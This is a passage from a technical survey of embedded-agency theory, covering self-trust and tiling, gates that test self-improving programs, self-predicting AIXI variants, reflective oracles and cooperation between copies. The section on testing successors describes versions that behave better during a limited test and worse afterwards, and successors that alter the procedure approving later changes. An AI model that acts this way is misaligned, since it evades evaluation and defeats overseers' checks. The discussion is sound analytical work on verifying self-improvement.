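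The five-and-ten problem also returns. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the ten is called off whenever it takes the five. If it never takes the ten, nobody can make money by correcting an absurd price for "I get nothing if I take the ten", so the agent can keep believing this and keep taking the five without breaking the theory's one condition. Being able to trust its later beliefs is not enough for it to learn what its untaken acts would bring about; it needs exploration or some further principle.

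### Agents that leave their successors alone

Demski and colleagues say that one self trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. This is a narrower question than whether a successor is right about everything. A property "tiles" if agents with that property have no motive to change it in their later selves, as one tile is followed by another of the same shape.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem concerns an updateless agent that picks its entire policy at once. The theorem assumes that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, so nobody rewards or punishes it for how it thinks. Any policy that includes self-rewriting then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one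 calculation, and no later self does any new reasoning that needs to be trusted.

An agent that chooses each act separately can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it gives probability *r* to its other choice being red, red is worth 5*r* and green is worth 10(1 − *r*). Red therefore looks better whenever *r* is above two-thirds, even though two greens would pay the most. An agent with this problem would have a good reason to modify itself.

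Their main theorem assumes such failures away and applies to agents that know how they will decide but not what they will decide. In outline, it compares forcing a later act with leaving it open:

1. Forcing a later act is worth as much as behaving the same way now and having the later self choose that act anyway.
2. No forced act is better than the best act open to the later self.
3. The agent expects its later self to do at least as well as that best act would.
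4. Forcing the act is therefore never strictly better than leaving it open.

For instance, the person with the fee gains nothing by committing in advance to attend even if she falls ill, as long as she expects to choose well once she knows how she feels. The theorem assumes that all the selves share one utility function and one prior, so it does not cover someone whose later preferences will differ.

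Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the third step requires the agent to know how good its later self's act will be, or to overestimate it, though it need not know which act that will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean requirement. The theorem also covers only modifications that change one response to one observation, and it assumes the agent is sure the change will work, so it offers little help to an agent considering a complete rewrite of itself.

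Later work has tried to relax these assumptions. In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski describes a second paper from 2025, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement in which any action might disrupt the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the third step, so that the agent may underestimate its later self by an amount that shrinks to zero on average as it learns. Demski is also studying when one logical inductor should trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. One represents human scientific progress and the other progress by AI.

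### Testing successors before accepting them

Developers of self-improving software usually test a new version instead of proving that it can be trusted. The program proposes a new version of itself, and an automatic gate accepts or rejects it. Moser and colleagues use the diagonal argument to show that no gate can accept all the real improvements and nothing else.

Suppose that a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and that the current version scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate that can read its own code, run the gate on itself, and output 0 if the gate accepts it or 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is no better than the current version or rejects an improvement. Moser and colleagues prove that the difficulty remains if the gate may make random errors up to a third of the time, or if it only has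 to find one improvement in a list of proposals.

They acknowledge that the result for gates is close to Rice's theorem, the classic result that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do. The result for gates shows that a gate that never accepts a bad successor must sometimes reject a good one. It does not rule out cautious gates. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad successor, and a useful gate could accept only candidates simple enough to check.

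Moser and colleagues recover their guarantees by limiting the test. A gate that runs a finite list of candidates for a fixed number of steps can find one that scores better within those steps, if one exists. But they also construct a chain of successors in which each version scores better than the last on the limited test and worse on the true measure. For example, each version might behave a little better during an hour-long test and a little worse for the rest of its life. Each acceptance would be correct by the gate's standard, but the final version could be far worse than the first.

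*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough for a single change, but repeated changes are harder to control because a successor may also alter the procedure that approves the next change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore holds that developers must recheck their guarantees whenever the improvement procedure changes. An agent that checked only its immediate successor would rely on that successor to check later ones.

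## Bayesian agents that predict their own actions

An agent that cannot prove what it will do can still use its past actions as data to update its probabilities for what it will do next, as it would when forecasting the weather. Researchers have designed several ideal agents that do this. The designs differ mainly in whether they let an agent treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world.

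Most of them modify AIXI, the decoupled agent that Marcus Hutter defined in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. At each step AIXI chooses an act *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in, so it averages over every environment ν that a computer program could produce:

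ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) = Σ w(ν | *h*) × ν(*e* | *h*, *a*)

Here *h* is the history so far and w(ν | *h*) is the weight AIXI gives to ν after that history. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ and gains weight if it predicts the percepts well. AIXI then compares all policies and follows one with the highest expected reward. Its actions are inputs to the formula and it assigns them no probabilities, so choosing an action never changes what AIXI believes.

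### Acts and policies as evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the agent inside its environment by adding a hidden state *s*. This state (for example, an infection the agent doesn't know it has) can influence both the agent's acts and its percepts. The agent's model includes a probability for each of its acts given each hidden state. These probabilities must all be above zero so that the agent can condition on any act.

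Causal and evidential agents forecast the next percept with different weights for the hidden state. If π is the agent's policy from now on, the forecasts are:

Causal: Σ P(*s* | *h*) × P(*e* | *s*, *h*, *a*)

Action-evidential: Σ P(*s* | *h*, *a*) × P(*e* | *s*, *h*, *a*)

Policy-evidential: Σ P(*s* | *h*, π) × P(*e* | *s*, *h*, π)

The causal agent learns about the hidden state only from the history. The action-evidential agent also counts its next action as evidence, and the policy-evidential agent counts everything it would do from then on, including in situations that may never arise. Causal decision theory has no separate version for policies, because an intervention carries no evidence about the hidden state. All three agents plan backwards from the last step, so they consider only policies that their later selves would carry out.

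The evidential agents choose differently in an example where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. Having a doctor remove it lowers utility by 4, leaving an infection untreated lowers it by 10, and stroking a kitten raises it by 1. An agent that doesn't go to the doctor is certain to meet a kitten if it is healthy, but meets one with probability only 0.2 if it is infected. In the agent's model, infected agents stroke a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2.

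Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, since stroking it would be a sign of infection. The action-evidential agent does not count this as evidence until it meets a kitten. It sees a 0.4 chance of falling ill without meeting one. If it does meet a kitten and leaves it alone, the chance that it is infected is only 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth:

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

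This is worse than the fee of 4, so it goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it would leave a kitten alone, takes this as a sign of health, and lowers its estimated chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten to 10/31. Skipping the doctor is now worth about −3.5, so it stays at home.

The −3.5 depends on Everitt and colleagues giving the agent a second act even when no kitten appears. This act has no effect, but they set its probability at one half, so conditioning on a whole policy halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls ill without meeting a kitten. Without the idle act, those histories would keep their full weight, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and both agents would go.

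The story makes more sense if leaving kittens alone is a lasting trait, found in four in five healthy agents and one in five infected ones. An agent with the trait is infected with probability 0.2, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. Everitt and colleagues describe the policy-evidential agent as updating on "the kind of agent I am", which fits this reading. But their formula conditions on sets of histories, and a history without a kitten is no evidence of how the agent would have treated one.

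Evidential agents may also turn down free information. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Taking one box without looking is worth $990,000 to the action-evidential agent. If it looked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. Before looking, it values that option at $501,000, so it prefers not to look. The causal agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking.

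### Planning by predicting oneself

The agents in these examples receive a finished model of themselves. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which learns one. It has a set of candidate policies that it might be following, and it weights them by how well they have predicted its acts. The weighted average, ζ, gives it a probability for each of its future acts. It then picks the act with the highest value of

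Q(*h*, *a*) = expected value of [*r* + γ × V(*h*, *a*, *e*)]

where *r* is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future, and V is the reward it expects if it behaves from then on as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI chooses only its present act and forecasts the rest, as a sophisticated agent does. A sophisticated agent works out its later choices from its later preferences, though, while Self-AIXI extrapolates them from its record. Cole Wyeth and three co-authors suggest in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that people plan in much the same way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

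Self-AIXI does much less planning than AIXI because it predicts its own later acts. AIXI has to find the best act at every later step before it can evaluate the present one. With two acts available at each of ten steps in a deterministic environment, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences to compare. Self-AIXI compares only the two present acts and predicts what it will do after each. It still has to average over anything it is unsure of, including its own later acts, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that such averages are usually much easier to approximate than the value of the best possible plan.

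A small example shows how one step of planning can grow into many. Suppose a job has three stages. Each stage costs the agent 1, finishing the third earns it 4, and it can stop at any point. At first it gives itself an even chance of carrying out any later stage:

| Stage it is deciding on | Value of going ahead | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Third | −1 + 4 = 3 | Goes ahead |
| Second | −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 | Goes ahead |
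| First | −1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.75 | Declines |

The whole job is worth 1, so AIXI would start it. Self-AIXI declines because it underestimates how likely its later selves are to finish. If it sometimes takes over jobs that others have begun, it will see itself finish them, and its probability of doing the later stages will rise towards 1. Starting a job will then be worth 1, so Self-AIXI will start one. Once its forecast includes its habit of looking one step ahead, looking one step ahead from that forecast amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on.

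An agent that is only offered new jobs will decline them all. It never observes its own actions at the later stages of a job, so nothing corrects its pessimistic predictions about them unless its prior connects those stages with something it does observe.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but their proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent's actual policy is among the candidates, so that its forecasts of itself become accurate. The second is that the predicted self doesn't fall much further short of the best possible play after an arbitrary act than after the acts the agent expects to take. The agent that meets only new jobs violates the second assumption. The shortfall is zero after it declines a job, as it expects to, but large if it starts one, because its predicted self would then throw away most of the gain.

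*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* constructs a set of candidates that includes the agent's own policy, which Catt and colleagues did not do. It uses reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that consult them. The condition on shortfalls is a bigger problem. Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for universal priors like AIXI's, and say that proving it for particular classes of models is still an open problem. An agent can do without the condition by looking further ahead as time passes, but then it loses much of the saving.

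*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also calls the original assumptions unjustified and proposes that Self-AIXI should occasionally act at random. In the example, the agent would then sometimes start a job by accident, go on to finish it, and learn that it finishes what it starts. With this change, the agent's long-run performance provably comes within a small margin of the optimum. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also stresses that Self-AIXI has to explore enough to gather correct data about the world. Exploration still has the drawbacks it had for the agent choosing between five and ten dollars, including the risk that the agent does something it cannot undo.

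Self-AIXI models itself, but it is still a decoupled agent, meaning that it updates its beliefs about the environment only on percepts and its beliefs about its policy only on its own actions. So however much it learns about itself, it can't conclude that another agent running the same program will act as it does.

### One prior for acts and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct way to remove this separation. Their agent, joint AIXI, has a single universal prior M over sequences in which acts and percepts alternate. It treats its own acts as further symbols to explain, and it predicts the next percept by ordinary conditioning:

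P(*e* | *h*, *a*) = M(*h*, *a*, *e*) / M(*h*, *a*)

When a Bayesian agent predicts its own actions, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting those actions as well as the agent's percepts, so the agent's choices are evidence about which world it is in. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

In a very simple test environment, the percept copies the act, so the agent receives 1 if it chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. AIXI learns this rule whatever it does, because copying is one of the environments it considers and its acts do not affect the weights it gives them. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem about prediction to show that joint AIXI may not learn the rule. There is an infinite sequence of acts along which its probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1. An adversary has to choose these acts, and no program can generate them.

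The universal prior includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The repair is to normalise them, dividing each by their sum. Suppose, for illustration, that joint AIXI gives 0.7 to the correct percept, 0.001 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.299 to the sequence ending there. After normalisation, the correct percept has probability 0.7/0.701, or about 0.999. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised agent's predictions converge on the truth in any deterministic environment in its class that never stops, even when an adversary picks the actions. Copying is such an environment, so the original failure must come from the probability that joint AIXI keeps reserving for no percept at all, even after it stops expecting the wrong one.

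These results don't settle how the agent would behave. Joint AIXI chooses acts for their reward and may never produce the adversary's sequence, so nobody knows whether it would do badly in a reasonable environment. Wyeth and Hutter think that normalisation probably doesn't help where the environment involves chance. The guarantee covers only percepts that follow the acts in the sequence, but to choose well, an agent must also predict what would follow an act it decides against.

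### Playing against a copy

Meulemans and colleagues also give their agents a single prior, over what they call universes. A universe λ is a complete account of how the agent and everything around it behave. The agent's overall forecast ρ is the weighted average of all the universes it considers. When it chooses an act, it revises the weights before it sees the result:

w(λ | *h*, *a*) = w(λ | *h*) × λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*)

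These agents violate the principle that a decision model should contain no probabilities for present acts. But ρ(*a* | *h*), the agent's overall probability for the act, is the same for every universe and only rescales the weights. λ(*a* | *h*), the act's probability in a particular universe, determines what the act is evidence for. If the agent's policy and its environment are independent in the prior, as they are for Self-AIXI, the act is no evidence about the environment, and an embedded agent that plans its whole future behaves exactly like a decoupled one.

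The twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows what happens when they are not independent. An agent plays against an opponent that may be running the same program, for these rewards:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Then:

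EU(cooperate) = 3*p*

EU(defect) = 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating is better when 7*p* > 5, or when *p* is above about 0.71. If the opponent is certain to be a copy, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. A causal decision theorist defects whatever *p* is, because she holds the opponent's choice fixed.

An agent can learn that it is facing a copy. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.1 that the opponent is a copy and otherwise expects the opponent to toss a coin each round. Suppose also that it cares only about the current round. At first it defects, and if the opponent really is a copy, the opponent defects too. A copy was certain to match the agent's choice and a coin-tosser had an even chance, so every match doubles the odds that the opponent is a copy:

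| Matching rounds so far | Probability of a copy | Probability of a match | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 | Cooperate |

Both copies do this calculation, so both cooperate from the fourth round on. An agent that wrongly believed its opponent was a copy would soon find out, because a single mismatch between their actions would rule that out.

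Meulemans and colleagues prove a more general result and also show when cooperation never begins. In their version the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and cooperating is best once the probability that the other agent is a copy exceeds one half. Let *m* be the prior probability that a stranger would defect forever against a defector. The agents learn to cooperate if their initial probability of a copy is above *m*/(1 + *m*), and otherwise they defect forever. If *m* is 0.2, the initial probability must exceed 1/6. If an agent starts at 0.1, its probability of a copy levels off at about 0.36, because two unrelated defectors would produce the same record as two copies.

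Cooperation therefore depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues appeal to simplicity to defend one that favours copies. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Describing a universe that runs this program twice takes only a few more bits than describing one that runs it once, while adding a second, unrelated program of the same length takes another 1,000. A universal prior halves a universe's weight for every extra bit, so it strongly favours the copies. The argument also applies to agents that share only part of their program, although the saving is smaller.

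A decoupled agent can also learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that if it considers an environment that copies its actions, it cooperates under much the same condition as an embedded agent. It behaves the same way, though it falsely believes that its cooperation causes its opponent's. The embedded agent's advantage is therefore that it has a better reason to expect its opponent to act as it does, since a rule that opponents copy one's actions is an odd thing to build into a prior.

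### When an act is only a symptom

The reasoning that favours cooperation with a copy also favours not stroking the kitten in the parasite story. In Everitt and colleagues' simpler version, there is no doctor, and the agent only decides whether to stroke a kitten it has already met. Half of all agents are infected, and infected agents stroke the kitten four times as often as healthy ones. An evidential agent values stroking at −7 and refraining at −2, so it refrains, while a causal agent values them at −4 and −5 and strokes the kitten. Refraining doesn't make any agent healthier, so the evidential agent gives up the pleasure of stroking and gains nothing.

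The embedded agents condition on their acts in the same way, so they have the same problem. Ellery Eells's defence of evidential decision theory partly answers it, because an agent that already knows how strongly kittens attract it learns little more from stroking one. A long record can partly substitute for this introspection, since an agent that has seen itself with many kittens has already learned most of what it could from the next one. But this reply also weakens the case for cooperating with a copy, which depends on the agent learning something new from its present choice.

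Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule because it makes cooperation possible and because it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. The second reason is one of convenience. Making cooperation possible is an advantage only where the correlation between acts is worth exploiting, as it is with the copy but not with the kitten. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer, since each does worse than the other in some of their examples.

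### Putting the agent into its own prior

The example with the coin-tossing opponent is flawed because both of its hypotheses treat the agent's own acts as random, when the agent is following a calculation that tells it to defect three times and then cooperate. Since neither hypothesis describes the agent correctly, it will keep giving its own next act a probability of one half, however long it plays.

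The grain of truth condition requires the agent's prior to give positive probability to the true process, which includes the agent itself. If the condition holds, the agent's forecasts of its percepts and its own acts almost certainly converge on the truth, even if the world never settles into a stable pattern. The prior also limits the agent's total forecasting error. If the true process has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the agent's expected excess surprise, added up over all time, is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

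The condition is hard to meet because the true universe depends on the prior. A decoupled agent can list the possible environments first and plan afterwards. An embedded agent's plan is part of the universe it is trying to list, and if it adds a universe to the list, its plan may change. With two agents the problem spreads:

1. Each agent lists the policies the other might have and works out its own best response.
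2. The first agent's best response may not be on the second agent's list, so the second agent adds it.
3. The second agent's beliefs have now changed, and its best response may change too.
4. The new response may not be on the first agent's list, so the first agent has to add it.

Nothing guarantees that this process ends, and AIXI has the same problem. A program can approximate AIXI's forecasts from below, but AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains another AIXI.

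In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid this problem with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *q*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. As in the diagonal argument, a program could try to contradict the oracle by asking whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputting 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly *q*. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is consistent.

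With such an oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include programs that reason as it does, and each can have hypotheses about the agent. Later work showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but it can never determine when they have. Wyeth and Hutter think a version of AIXI built on these oracles is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agency.

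Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to universes and add an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. An agent that relies on it can consider universes full of other agents that do the same, without an endless regress of forecasts about forecasts. They prove that such a predictor exists.

### Equilibria between agents that resemble each other

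A Nash equilibrium, the ordinary equilibrium of game theory, holds the other players' policies fixed. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Spohn's dependency equilibria drop this assumption and start from a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act a player might take has the highest expected utility for her, conditional on her taking it.

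Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. A player then gets 3 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting. Spohn lets the probability of defection shrink towards zero, so in the limit both players are certain to cooperate but the value of defecting is still defined. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since the players' acts may be independent.

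Meulemans and colleagues use this limiting device to define embedded equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what will happen. The agents may still disagree about what would follow an action that nobody takes. In an embedded equilibrium, they also share the same beliefs about how their policies depend on each other. For example, they may all know that a designer gave them the same program.

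Spohn describes which distributions are stable but not how players might arrive at one, so the newer theory adds an account of learning. In a repeated game where every agent sees all the acts and knows its own rewards, embedded agents that plan their whole future get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof requires a grain of truth and a positive probability for every act. If the agents also have identical priors, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium.

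The theories also explain the dependence between acts differently. Spohn attributes it to the players' decisions, which can be common causes of what they do. In the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues study, within any given universe, each agent's act depends only on the history. The acts are correlated only in the beliefs of an agent that doesn't know which universe it is in. As the agent learns, its own acts surprise it less and less, and the correlation comes to depend on the tiny probabilities it still gives to other universes.

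### No data on acts never taken

Those tiny probabilities can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose that two agents have each cooperated with an opponent for a long time, under the rewards 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both are 99.9 per cent sure that the next round will bring mutual cooperation. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.1 per cent:

| | Both defect | Only the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
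|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 |
| Second agent | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 3 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 |

The first agent cooperates and the second defects, although their forecasts of the next round are almost identical. If the second agent is wrong about its opponent, it will find out as soon as it defects, but the first may never discover such an error because it never defects.

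The problem becomes much worse when agents also have to learn what their acts are worth. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this general setting any combination of deterministic policies, even bad ones, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. If an agent believes that departing from its policy would bring disaster, it never departs, and so it never observes anything that contradicts the belief. The five-and-ten problem has the same structure. The result also holds for decoupled agents, with the corresponding version of Nash equilibrium. A grain of truth does not help, because it makes forecasts accurate only for what actually happens.

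Curiosity partly solves this problem. A Bayesian agent with a broad prior will try an act if it thinks the value of the information outweighs the expected loss. But if it expects disaster, it won't think the information is worth the risk. Stronger methods make the agent experiment even when it expects to be worse off for doing so. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting such methods for embedded agents to future work.

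The adaptation will not be simple because a random act is poor evidence about a deliberate one, as with the security guard who might steal. Suppose that two cooperating copies each defect at random in one round out of a hundred, independently of each other. When one defects at random, its twin cooperates 99 times out of a hundred, and the defector then gets 5. If the defector took these rounds as evidence of what deliberate defection brings, it would start to defect on purpose. Its twin would draw the same conclusion, and both would get 1. To avoid this, an agent has to model acts that come from its reasoning separately from acts that come from a random device.

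### Unlimited computation

None of these agents could run on a real computer. The best result so far is limit-computability, which allows unlimited time and memory. The constructions show that an agent without limits on size and speed can predict itself and others like it without contradiction. Because they set those limits aside, they don't refute the argument that an agent is too small to contain a complete model of itself.

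This idealisation also limits the theory's account of successors, because an agent that can already compute everything it needs has little reason to want a faster version of itself. Wyeth and Hutter call unbounded computation the serious limitation of the reflective-oracle version of AIXI, and say it is unclear how that agent would treat its own improvement.

Meulemans and colleagues offer their agents as an idealised model of current AI agents, which often use one predictive model for both their actions and their observations. However, the convergence theorems apply to these systems only if a system's hypotheses include a correct description of the process that contains it. For a predictor of limited size, that process includes the predictor itself.
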